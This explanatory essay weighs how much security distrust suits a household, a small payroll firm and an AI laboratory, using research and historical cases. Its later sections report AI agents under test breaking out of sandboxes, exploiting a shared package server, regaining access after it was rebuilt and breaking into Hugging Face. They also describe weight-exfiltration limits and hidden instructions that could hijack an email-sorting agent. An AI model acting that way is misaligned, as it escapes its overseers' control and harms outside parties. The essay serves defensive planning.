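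The calculation is different for someone who handles other people's money. Suppose the payroll firm's bookkeeper phones the client to confirm every emailed request to send wages to a new account. At 20 calls a month and five minutes a call, the calls take 20 hours a year, or $600 at $30 an hour. If a fraudulent change would cost $40,000, the calls pay for themselves if they prevent one fraud every 67 years.

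### Rules that people work around

Employees face many such demands at once. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They found that people weigh the effort of each rule against its benefits to themselves and the company. The researchers call the limited effort that employees will give the *compliance budget*, and they want companies to manage it as carefully as money. If a pointless monthly password change uses up that effort, employees may have none left for an important rule.

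In the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse adds that the burden accumulates from one task to the next, and that the perceived burden matters more than the measured burden. Examples include 30 minutes a day spent logging in and two hours a month spent updating passwords. Some people buy a "mouse-jiggler", a device that moves the mouse so that the screen never locks. Others stop answering email from home, or leave the company.

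Seventeen interviews can't show how big the budget is or when it runs out. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) drew on 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each at one multinational company. In those interviews, 108 employees said they took active steps to protect sensitive information. Many of them also broke the rules, usually because compliance would have stopped or slowed their work.

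| Problem | What employees did instead | How many of the 118 mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls blocked a task | Used unapproved methods, such as renaming a file to get it past a filter | 43 |
| Too many passwords to remember | Wrote them down | 37 |
| New access took too long to arrive | Used a colleague's login | 13 |
| Poor remote connection | Kept working copies of files on a laptop | 12 |

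One employee said a new colleague waited four months for access to the systems, used other people's logins in the meantime, and left shortly after getting it. Another employee copied files onto an unencrypted memory stick because nobody had supplied an encrypted one. The interviewees were volunteers who answered a company newsletter, and the counts include only people who brought the subject up, so the counts don't show how common each workaround was.

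Workarounds also make real intrusions harder to spot. If three people share a login, the firm's records won't show which of them opened a file, and an intruder using that login will look like one of them. Kirlappos and colleagues note that widespread rule-breaking produces noise that hides the signs of an attack. In the earlier example, the alarm sounded on 1 per cent of clean machines, and a machine that set it off had an 8 per cent chance of being compromised. If workarounds made the alarm sound on 3 per cent of clean machines, that chance would fall to about 3 per cent.

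Nineteen people mentioned precautions that took very little effort or came with some other change. For example, staff cleared away their papers each evening after the company moved them to shared desks, because they didn't know where they would sit the next day.

People also get tired of security at home. *Human factors* (2009), an online column about the compliance budget, used the phrase "security fatigue". NIST researchers took it up in *Security Fatigue* (2016), after interviewing 40 ordinary computer users about online security. Most described weariness or resignation. Some doubted that anyone would bother to attack them, and some thought protecting their data was a job for the bank or the shop. The interviews didn't measure whether tired users suffered more attacks, but someone who has stopped paying attention to warnings will probably miss the occasional one that matters.

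### A trial of phishing training

Many employers try to keep staff alert by sending them fake phishing emails and giving a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025) tested this at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Over eight months they sent ten fake campaigns to more than 19,500 employees, whom they randomly assigned to receive one of several kinds of lesson after clicking, or no lesson.

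The trained employees fell for the emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained ones. The email's content mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent clicked a link about their Outlook password, but about 31 per cent clicked one about a change to the holiday policy. Employees who had recently taken the hospital's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

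The effect was small partly because few people studied the lesson. Many closed the page at once, and most spent no more than a minute on it. Those who finished an interactive version were about 19 per cent less likely to fall for a later phishing email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Suppose each of the payroll firm's eight employees has a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a given email. The chance that at least one of them clicks is 57 per cent. If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points, the chance of at least one click falls to 50 per cent. The intruder needs only one click, so the firm gains more from limiting what a click can do than from asking eight people to suspect every message.

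### Why precautions pile up

A company that discovered all this might still find it hard to drop a rule, for a logical reason that Herley (2016) gives in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Suppose the payroll firm believes that a password must have at least 12 characters to be secure. To prove this wrong, someone would have to show that no thief will ever guess some shorter password, and nobody can observe that today. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but a believer in long passwords can reply that a thief just hasn't guessed it yet.

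The opposite claim, that 12 characters are enough, is easy to test, because a single guessed password refutes it. A failure can therefore show that a precaution was insufficient, but no observation can show that one was unnecessary. Herley compares the result to a ratchet, since people have reason to add precautions after new attacks but never have a conclusive reason to remove any.

Claiming only that a precaution improves security doesn't help much. If two groups of users do equally well with and without it, its supporters can always say that it is like a lifeboat, which makes no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks.

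Rules that make sense separately can become impossible together. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a theft at one site from exposing another. Someone who follows this rule for 100 accounts, with random passwords of moderate strength, has to remember as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. (A password manager, which stores them, avoids this at the price of one more program to trust.)

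Fear of blame also discourages people from opposing useless security measures. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post about the paper *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) pointed out that a politician who opposes a useless measure will take the blame for the next attack, even if the measure would not have stopped it.

Schneier called Herley's argument "both true and not true". He agreed about the ratchet, but thought people could still estimate what different measures achieve for their cost and choose between them. Herley replied in the comments that he agreed, as long as people say in advance what result would count against a measure. No result can count against it if they can always fall back on "a sufficiently motivated attacker".

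One way the paper suggests doing this is to set a time limit. The prediction "someone will guess this password" can never be proved wrong, because someone might still guess it later. Adding "within two years" makes it testable. Another way is to state the conditions in which a precaution should make a difference. The firm might claim that a thief who steals its file of hashed passwords will break into a smaller share of the accounts with long passwords than of those with short ones. A real theft, or a rehearsal with a copy of the file, could prove that wrong.

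Researchers can also compare controls in trials, as the hospital study did with training. Trials work best for common events such as clicks. Suppose 1 firm in 100 has an intruder each year, and a precaution halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 firms with the precaution and 4,700 without it for a year. Herley says that for an attack that hits one person in a million each year, researchers would need to watch millions of people for several years.

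The firm can often avoid this problem, because it doesn't have to prove that an old precaution was unnecessary. If a cheaper one stops the same attack and keeps passing tests designed to break it, the firm can drop the more expensive one. Institutions do sometimes relax their precautions. In 2017 NIST told organisations to stop requiring scheduled password changes when there was no sign of theft. Another of Schneier's readers recalled that companies once rushed to patch any flaw that a worm could use, then went back to their ordinary schedules when worms became rarer. That slower patching is now worth reconsidering, since AI can turn a published fix into an attack within a day.

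### Two suspicions that nobody confirmed

A suspicion about a particular machine can be just as hard to give up. In October 2013 Dragos Ruiu, the Canadian researcher who named badBIOS, told the technology site Ars Technica that he had been investigating it for three years. It began when a MacBook Air with a newly installed operating system updated its own startup firmware and then refused to start from a CD. He said that he saw similar behaviour on machines with other operating systems, and that one laptop kept exchanging data with another after he had removed its wireless cards and unplugged its power cable, stopping only when he disconnected its speaker and microphone. He concluded that infected machines were communicating by high-pitched sound.

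Each part of this was possible. Later that year, two German researchers showed that ordinary laptops could exchange data by near-inaudible sound across almost 20 metres, though only at about 20 bits a second. This made the story a little easier to believe, but it was not evidence that anyone had infected Ruiu's laptops. Other specialists examined the firmware and files Ruiu released and found nothing malicious. Nachreiner looked into the story and found that nobody had produced a sample of the malware.

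The second case did more damage. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spy chips on server circuit boards sold by Super Micro, an American company whose suppliers manufactured in China. It cited 17 unnamed sources and said the chips had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Super Micro's shares fell about 40 per cent in a day.

Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied Bloomberg's report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An outside firm hired by Super Micro tested boards, including some of the types the article described, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in 2021, which described US counterintelligence investigations of Super Micro. Nobody has publicly shown a board with one of the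 chips on it.

That absence is better evidence against the implants than a clean scan is against malware, because an intruder can delete malware remotely but can't remove a chip from thousands of boards in other people's buildings. If almost 30 companies had boards with the chip, somebody would probably have shown one publicly in eight years. The absence doesn't quite settle the question, because the boards could be secret evidence in an investigation. A government buying servers for its spies might reasonably inspect them anyway, since such an implant is feasible. An ordinary company that threw out its Super Micro servers because of the article would certainly have lost money to avoid a danger that nobody has confirmed.

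### The search for moles at the CIA

Distrust can do more harm when an organisation directs it at its own people. James Angleton ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974. He had good reason to worry about enemy agents inside the agency, because his friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, turned out to be a Soviet spy.

In December 1961 a Soviet intelligence officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, defected to the United States. He told the CIA that it had a mole, and that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed him, so anyone who contradicted Golitsyn seemed to confirm his warning. When another Soviet officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and disagreed with Golitsyn, the CIA confined Nosenko for more than three years. It found no proof that he was a fraud, and later accepted him as genuine and paid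 him compensation.

Meanwhile, the CIA investigated dozens of its own officers, guided partly by Golitsyn's vague clues, such as a surname beginning with K. The investigations ended or stalled several careers and found no mole. Operations against the Soviet Union suffered too, because officers treated people who offered to spy for the CIA as probable plants. In 1980 Congress passed a law that let the CIA compensate officers it had wrongly harmed.

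Some former officers went on defending the hunt, and a few still believed that Nosenko was a plant. Moles were a real danger. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985 and exposed many of the agency's Soviet sources before his arrest in 1994. Angleton's search had ended before Ames began spying, and it may have helped him by making the agency reluctant to suspect its own staff again.

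### Is paranoia ever sensible?

Angleton's opponents really were trying to deceive him. Habryka (2025), who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argues in *Paranoia* that people in that position have fewer good options than outsiders think. *Paranoia* begins with a market for used cars. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer less. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers the average quality and the price again, until only bad cars are left. A buyer could pay for an inspection, but the dealer might also own the inspection company and the agency that certifies inspectors. The owner of a suspect laptop has a similar problem if the intruder controls the malware scanner.

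Habryka describes three ways people respond. They shut out information, as courts do when they keep some evidence from juries, or he did when he stopped listening to the US public health agency during the COVID-19 pandemic. They purge the people they suspect, as the US government did in the early Cold War. Or they become unpredictable so that nobody can plan around them. President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war.

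Habryka calls these reactions, which can look mad from outside, "by-and-large an appropriate response" to able adversaries, though far from the best possible one. He admits that purges catch innocent people and that paranoid people damage everything around them. He wants people to avoid behavior that forces others into paranoia.

Habryka's readers raised several objections. The most detailed critic said that the examples didn't fit the car market, that Nixon was making a threat rather than coping with deception, and that Habryka hadn't shown why there should be exactly three strategies. The critic also thought Habryka had missed a central point, that paranoid people are often selective. They reject everything from one source and believe almost anything from others who distrust it too. Angleton's trust in Golitsyn fits this description well.

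Habryka answered that in his experience people usually do all three together. He also sketched a model in which a strong agent simulates a weaker one to find inputs that will make it do what the strong agent wants. The weaker agent can ignore the inputs its opponent controls, hide how it makes decisions, or make itself harder to predict. This list replaces purging with secrecy, so it gives little support to the original three.

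Another reader warned, and Habryka agreed, that someone can cause paranoia on purpose. A cult teaches its members to distrust everyone else, and a politician can start a purge that will target rivals. An intruder could do the same to the payroll firm by sending a fake security alert that frightens the bookkeeper into typing a password. Other readers suggested less drastic remedies, such as reputation, warranties and open investigations.

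Habryka offers anecdotes but doesn't compare how people fare with and without these strategies, so his claim that they are often appropriate is hard to test. Mild versions make sense for a small firm. When bank details arrive by email, the firm can ignore them and call the client on a number it already has. A manager can check a few payments at random, so a thief can't know which ones will get through. The extreme versions are worse. A firm that distrusts every alert loses its means of finding an intruder, and staff who improvise to seem unpredictable may do what the intruder hoped for, because many frauds work by getting someone to break a routine.

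### A warning that nobody acted on

Too little suspicion can also be very expensive. In November 2013 thieves got into the network of Target, an American retail chain, using login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put malware on the tills to copy customers' card numbers. According to a March 2014 report by US Senate committee staff, Target's new security software raised alerts on 30 November and again on 2 December, as the thieves installed tools to send the data out. Staff in Bangalore reportedly passed the warning to the security team in Minneapolis, which did not act on it.

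Target began to respond only after federal investigators contacted it on 12 December, and it removed most of the malware three days later. By then the thieves had about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people. Target later put the cost at $292 million before insurance.

Suppose it costs $500 to investigate an alert. With $292 million at stake, a single investigation is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1 in 584,000 chance that the alert is real and that acting on it would prevent the loss. But a company that investigated all 300 alerts it got each day would spend about $55 million a year, and would have to prevent a theft of this size roughly every five years to break even. If it investigated only the three most serious alerts each day, it would spend about $550,000 a year.

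Target's software had reportedly given these alerts its highest severity rating, so even the cheaper policy would probably have included them. The staff also had something definite to check, because the software had already identified the malware and it was still on the company's machines. By contrast, nobody could find the malware that Ruiu described or the chips that Bloomberg described.

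## How much distrust suits a household, a company and an AI laboratory?

Target had good reason to investigate an alert that a family could sensibly ignore. The right level of suspicion depends on what an intruder could steal, who would want it, and how much time and money a response would take. These differ greatly between a family, the eight-person payroll firm and a company that develops advanced AI models.

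### The household

Most families have savings, photographs and private messages to lose. Their email account deserves more protection than their other accounts, because whoever controls it can reset the passwords to most of the others.

In the United States, how much of a bank theft a family bears depends heavily on how soon it tells the bank. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from personal accounts, limits a customer's liability to $50 if they report a stolen card or access code within two business days of learning of the theft, and to $500 if they take longer. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, they can be liable, without limit, for later transfers that a report would have prevented.

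Suppose a thief takes $2,000 from a family's account on the 15th of every month, starting in January, and the first statement goes out on 31 January. The 60 days end on 1 April. If nobody checks the account until the end of September, the family could lose the $12,000 taken in the six transfers after 1 April. If the bank's app sends an alert for every payment and the family reports the first theft at once, it loses at most $50.

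If this happened to 1 family in 100 each year (an invented rate), the $12,000 would average $120 a year per family. Using a separate computer only for banking might halve the chance of a theft, which would save $60 a year. Free payment alerts would save $119.50. Once the alerts were on, the separate computer would save only another 25 cents, so in this example limiting the loss saves far more than distrusting the laptop.

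Regulation E doesn't cover a payment that a fraudster talks the customer into sending, and it generally excludes wire transfers. The bank may dispute a claim, and it usually has ten business days to investigate before it must provisionally return the money. For credit cards, another federal rule limits the customer's liability to $50, or to nothing if the thief used only the card number online.

Brokerage accounts have no equivalent limit. Some brokers promise refunds to customers who have followed their security advice, but a dispute may go to arbitration. Even without the password, a thief with enough personal details can open an account in the victim's name at another broker and ask for the investments to be moved there. A family with most of its savings in a brokerage account should turn on alerts and ask whether the broker can lock outgoing transfers.

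A family should consider criminals who use automated tools on large numbers of people, and anyone with a grudge who knows a password or can pick up the phone. It can leave out intelligence agencies and malicious firmware. A LessWrong administrator made a similar assessment in *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, posted in April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The administrator expected data breaches, supply-chain attacks, ransomware and cryptocurrency theft to get worse for ordinary people.

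The same post warned users not to rely on the forum to keep secrets. A thief who stole the forum's database would most likely scan it automatically for passwords, cryptocurrency keys and keys to AI services, so anyone who had ever put one in a draft or a private message should replace it. The advice is sensible for any small website, because a family can't secure the site but can stop storing valuable secrets there.

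A household should also stop relying on codes sent by text message to protect important accounts, because a thief may persuade the phone company to move the number to another SIM card. It can instead use a *security key*, a small device that proves the owner's identity to a website. The key responds only to the site where the owner registered it, so a fake copy of the email provider's page captures nothing a thief can use. The key doesn't help if malware takes over the browser after the owner has logged in. Two keys that cost $60 and protect $90,000 are worth buying if they lower the chance of losing it all by more than about 1 in 1,500. The second key is a spare, and the household should also keep recovery codes on paper.

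Backups need some protection from an attacker who controls the laptop. According to the LessWrong post, mass ransomware campaigns have so far left consumer online backups alone, probably because deleting them has not been worth the effort. Cheaper AI could change that. The administrator therefore recommends keeping the app that generates login codes off the computer and never letting the backup site remember the browser. One reader went further and suggested rotating about five USB drives and testing the oldest before overwriting it. Even two drives would protect most families' photographs from such an attacker, provided one is always unplugged.

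Someone who installs programs from many small projects needs more precautions. They can run those programs in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that keeps them away from the family's files. They can also install an outgoing firewall, which shows a prompt before a program contacts an unfamiliar address and so may reveal malware sending data out. But the prompts are frequent, and a tired user will soon approve them all. Most families would do better to install fewer programs.

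The signs that deserve a quick response mostly come from outside the laptop, such as an alert for a payment nobody made, a notice that somebody has changed a password, or a phone that suddenly loses service. The family should ring the bank on the number on the back of the card, change the email password from a phone, and then deal with the laptop. They don't need to wipe it just because it crashed or ran slowly for a morning.

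The family can skip scheduled password changes, hardware inspections and a separate computer for banking. It can also skip security keys for minor accounts, because nobody can copy a key, and replacing a lost one means registering the new one with every account.

The comments under the LessWrong post show how to agree in advance on when to become more suspicious. One reader wanted the site to email users their old private messages and then delete them from its database. A member of the site's team objected that users expect to find their messages when they return, and put the chance of someone publishing them below 5 per cent. Another commenter proposed deleting the messages quickly if similar sites leaked theirs or the risk began to look much higher. The idea won cautious support, but LessWrong might itself be among the first sites to leak.

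For a family, the equivalent events are a breach at a service it uses, ransomware that starts deleting consumer backups, and reports that criminals are blackmailing ordinary people with details from the victims' emails. A downloadable model that could cheaply take over a fully updated browser and escape its sandbox would also be a reason to move banking to a separate device. A family needs a higher level of distrust for as long as it holds a lot of cryptocurrency, because no bank will refund stolen coins.

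### The payroll firm

The firm has to protect its clients' money, about a thousand people's personal details and a monthly deadline. It can't count on a refund as a family can. In the United States, Regulation E covers only personal accounts, and a business may have to bear the loss from a fraudulent transfer if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on.

The company's threat model already includes automated attacks on the timesheet portal, an email tailored to one bookkeeper, a dismissed employee and a stray AI agent. Official assessments support concentrating on familiar attack routes. The UK's NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027, mainly by improving existing techniques. It also expected only highly capable states to exploit AI's full potential in the near term, but criminals using ARTEX have done a lot of damage with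 far less capability.

In April 2026 the UK government told businesses to take the same steps against AI attacks as against traditional threats, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. The steps include Cyber Essentials certification, which covers protection against the most common attacks, and using the NCSC's free Early Warning service.

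In June, officials from six agencies, including the NCSC and CISA, signed NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They asked organisations to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that none of this was new, but warned that AI leaves less time to do it.

Patching faster has its limits. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that AI will uncover many hidden flaws in quick succession and force organisations to make a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. In Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, he argues that they will also have to expose less to the internet. Suppose the firm uses 40 programs and each needs three urgent fixes a year, or 120 in all. If only four accept connections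 from outside, 12 of those fixes need attention the same day. Taking two of the four offline cuts the 12 to six and also protects against flaws that have no fix yet.

The agencies don't rank their measures for a firm with eight employees and almost no budget. A reasonable order would be:

1. **Find everything that faces the internet and close what the firm doesn't need.** This takes a few hours and costs almost nothing. It includes old accounts, the dismissed employee's login and, if clients can send timesheets some other way, the portal.
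2. **Protect the email, bank and payroll logins with security keys.** At $30 each, two keys for each of eight people cost $480. That is worthwhile if they lower the chance of a $40,000 theft by more than 1.2 percentage points over the keys' life.
3. **Confirm changes to bank details by phone**, and approve payments on a device that doesn't use the firm's login service.
4. **Turn on automatic updates and replace unsupported equipment**, starting with the router.
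5. **Keep a disconnected backup and practise restoring it**, ideally in the week after wages have gone out.

Closing systems comes before patching because a service that has been removed needs no updates. Payment checks come before better malware detection because they work even when detection fails. A firm with no good backup might reasonably move the last item to second.

The firm should stop assuming that a request is genuine because it comes from a client's real email account, or that a computer is safe because it is on the office network. It also has to decide how far to trust its own AI agents.

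### AI agents with staff logins

Suppose the bookkeeper lets an AI agent use the bookkeeper's login to sort incoming email and prepare payroll changes. The agent has all the bookkeeper's access while it reads messages from strangers, any of which may contain hidden instructions. The firm's records also won't show whether the bookkeeper or the agent made a change.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, drew on the Hugging Face break-in to recommend giving agents only the permissions they need, issuing them credentials that expire quickly, and strictly limiting where they can send data. It also advises examining an agent's actions as a sequence, because each step may look harmless by itself.

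At the payroll firm, the agent would have its own account. It could read the timesheet inbox and draft changes, but a person would have to use a separate account, which the agent can't use, to send emails and approve new bank details. The agent's access would expire at the end of each working day, and its computer could connect only to the email and payroll services. If the agent misbehaved or a stranger tricked it, the firm would have to check some drafts but would not lose any wages.

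Expiry matters because keys end up in unexpected places, and an expired key is useless to a thief who finds it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that the agents found 14 working Hugging Face access keys in a public dataset. They also obtained access to one of OpenAI's own servers, and that access would have lasted a year.

The firm should act on signs such as a new rule that forwards email outside, a login by someone on holiday, any use of a decoy password or a call from a supplier that has been hacked. Somebody must have authority to disconnect a machine without waiting for a meeting, even on payday. The alliance also suggests that larger companies have an AI model ready on their own computers. Hugging Face had to switch to one during the break-in, and the safeguards on a commercial model may stop it from analysing an attacker's code.

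The firm can skip buying a complete zero trust system, inspecting firmware and trying to fix every published flaw. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave* also says that organisations need not fix every flaw, and puts internet-facing systems and critical business programs first.

The firm should raise its level of distrust if CISA lists a flaw in software it uses, or if another payroll company or the firm's backup provider confirms a break-in. It should also do so when a downloadable model can solve AISI's Zero Energy network, which could happen in 2027. A firm that had relied on its attackers being mediocre would then need someone watching its network at night, probably a hired service. The firm can lower the level for a system it has shut down or records it has deleted, but not just because it has had a quiet year.

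### The AI laboratory

A laboratory's model weights may have been very expensive to train, and a thief who copies them can run the model without any of its safeguards. The laboratory's research methods are also worth stealing, and an intruder could corrupt a model without copying anything. Outsiders can be harmed too if one of the laboratory's own models escapes from a test environment, as several did in 2026.

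An AI laboratory has to plan for attackers whom a family or small firm can ignore. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of defences against the fifth and highest level of attacker on RAND's scale. It describes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion and a state's existing spying network. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with government specialists and security staff from the laboratories. It treats a misbehaving model as a kind of insider, although this version has no measures aimed specifically at such a model.

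The main proposal is to keep the most valuable models on a network with no connection to the internet. Smaller networks inside it, called *weight enclaves*, hold the weights. Only software that the laboratory has tested and signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments run outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the larger network.

A hardware limit on how fast data can leave each enclave is the last line of defence. It doesn't have to recognise a theft, because it works on size alone:

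time needed to remove the weights = size of the weights / outbound limit

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the enclave runs a thousand copies of the model, each sending out 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second at about four bytes each. The link out of the enclave has to carry 200 kilobytes a second, so a thief who used all of that capacity would need about 58 days to copy the weights. If the thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, it would take about two weeks. With a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, copying the uncompressed weights would take more than three years, but the link could carry the output of only 50 copies of the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what researchers need.

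The other proposals also avoid depending on one supplier or one person. Encrypted links between buildings would pass through two devices from different manufacturers. The most sensitive areas would have no windows or wireless equipment, and two authorised people would always be present there. The AI chips would protect their own memory even from the computers they sit in. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips do this only partly.

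Much of this is unproven. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state. It also acknowledges that nobody can reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029, laboratories will be able to activate this level of security within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years to produce, so a laboratory that waits for proof of a state attack will start too late.

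There is no finished official standard for AI data center security yet. NIST published a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026, which contains basic recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* advises starting from a proven general standard and adding to it.

### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April, before the summer's incidents. The company cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and made internal services verify each other before communicating.

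That work did not cover the tests where the trouble occurred, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic admits it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment, and in July it disclosed that one such environment had been left open to the internet by mistake. It now asks partners who test its models without the usual cyber safeguards to keep the tests off the internet by default, check the settings before every test, and store access keys outside the test environment. It also asks them to have the model try to escape before testing begins, ideally inside a second sealed environment.

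OpenAI's failure was different. Its test machines had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared server called Artifactory, which stores software packages and can fetch more from elsewhere. The agents exploited that server to reach the internet. OpenAI is now restricting outgoing traffic to an approved list, running risky code in virtual machines, and adding separate network controls around the virtual machines and the whole cluster. It is also isolating or replacing shared services that agents could use to bypass these restrictions.

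These changes amount to an "assume breach" policy. A laboratory should stop trusting its own test machines, its internal services and any claim that a network is sealed unless someone has recently tried to get out of that network. But both companies are describing their own repairs, and no outsider has published a measurement of how well the repairs work.

### Six days in July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that something was wrong. The company's own timeline shows agents using Artifactory to reach outside computers on 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. On 26 June they gained administrator access to the server.

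The server stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it, staff saw unusual activity and opened a security investigation. They closed the route to administrator access and put a rebuilt server online early on 6 July. Within two days the agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt server too, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face. A laboratory should therefore treat an unexplained connection out of a sealed network as a confirmed breach. It should keep the affected service offline until it knows how the connection happened, even if it has already fixed one flaw.

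OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Whether such a rule is practical depends on how much of a laboratory's computing each pause stops. Suppose the computing costs $2 million a day, so pausing all of it for an hour would cost about $83,000. With $1 billion at stake, the *R*/*L* rule would justify that pause at a probability of about 1 in 12,000. But ten false alarms a day, each stopping everything for an hour, would waste over 40 per cent of the laboratory's computing time. If each alarm stopped only the 1 per cent of machines involved, the waste would be about 0.4 per cent. OpenAI is developing tools that can stop particular tests without pausing everything else.

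An incident at another laboratory is also a reason to act. Anthropic began reviewing its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. The review found an incident from April that had gone unnoticed for about three months.

### The cost to research

Security on this scale slows research. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models' work in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited form of this work fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately. OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that in August a "significant number" of workloads were still waiting to meet the new requirements,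 and the company's largest planned training run of its kind was on hold.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Neither company has published the total cost, and not all of it was for network security, so outsiders can't judge whether the work was good value.

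SL5 could place greater limits on how a laboratory trains and sells its models. Thiergart and colleagues warn that training one model across several sites might become infeasible. The network they propose has no publicly accessible parts, so a laboratory can't sell access to a model that exists only there. They argue that the most advanced models will be valuable mainly for the research they do inside the company. But a laboratory that still depends on customers would have to keep some valuable weights on less protected machines.

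A laboratory should skip the most expensive precautions for most of its work. Older models, ordinary office laptops and public websites need good corporate security, but not shielded rooms. The laboratory can also skip some physical defences if it is guarding only against theft of the weights, and not against sabotage or theft of its research methods. It should still plan for buildings and chips, because it can't catch up on that later.

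A laboratory should raise its level of distrust when a model crosses a stated threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and that the model therefore needed stronger safeguards during development. Plans to automate most of a laboratory's research, or a confirmed theft from a competitor, are equally good reasons to raise the level. Cheap open models make a laboratory's attackers more capable, but once anyone can download a model as good as one the laboratory is guarding, that model's weights are no longer worth keeping in a shielded room.

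### The three cases side by side

The Five Eyes statement warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. A company or laboratory should therefore review its level of distrust every few months, as well as after the events in the table. Once a year is probably enough for a family.

| | Household | Company such as the payroll firm | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can lose | Savings, photographs, private messages, the email account | Clients' money, staff records, the ability to pay wages on time | Model weights, research methods, control of its own models |
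| Attackers to include | Automated criminals, someone with a grudge | Those, plus tailored fraud, former staff and stray AI agents | All of these, plus top-priority state operations, insiders and its own models |
| What to stop trusting | Text-message codes, small websites with secrets, backups the laptop can erase | Emailed bank details, the office network, AI agents with staff logins | Test machines, shared internal services, any one supplier or employee |
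| Signs to act on | Unknown payments, changed passwords, a phone that loses service | New forwarding rules, odd logins, use of a decoy password, a hacked supplier | Any unexplained outgoing connection, another laboratory's incident |
| Precautions to skip | Hardware checks, a separate banking computer, keys for minor accounts | Firmware inspection, a full zero trust system, chasing every flaw | SL5 protection for older models and ordinary office work |
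| Raise the level when | A service it uses leaks, ransomware deletes consumer backups, it buys a lot of cryptocurrency | A similar firm is hacked, CISA lists a flaw in its software, an open model solves Zero Energy | A model crosses a capability threshold, AI takes over most research, a competitor loses its weights |
| Lower the level when | It sells the cryptocurrency or closes an account | It shuts down a system or deletes old records | An equally good open model makes the weights less valuable |
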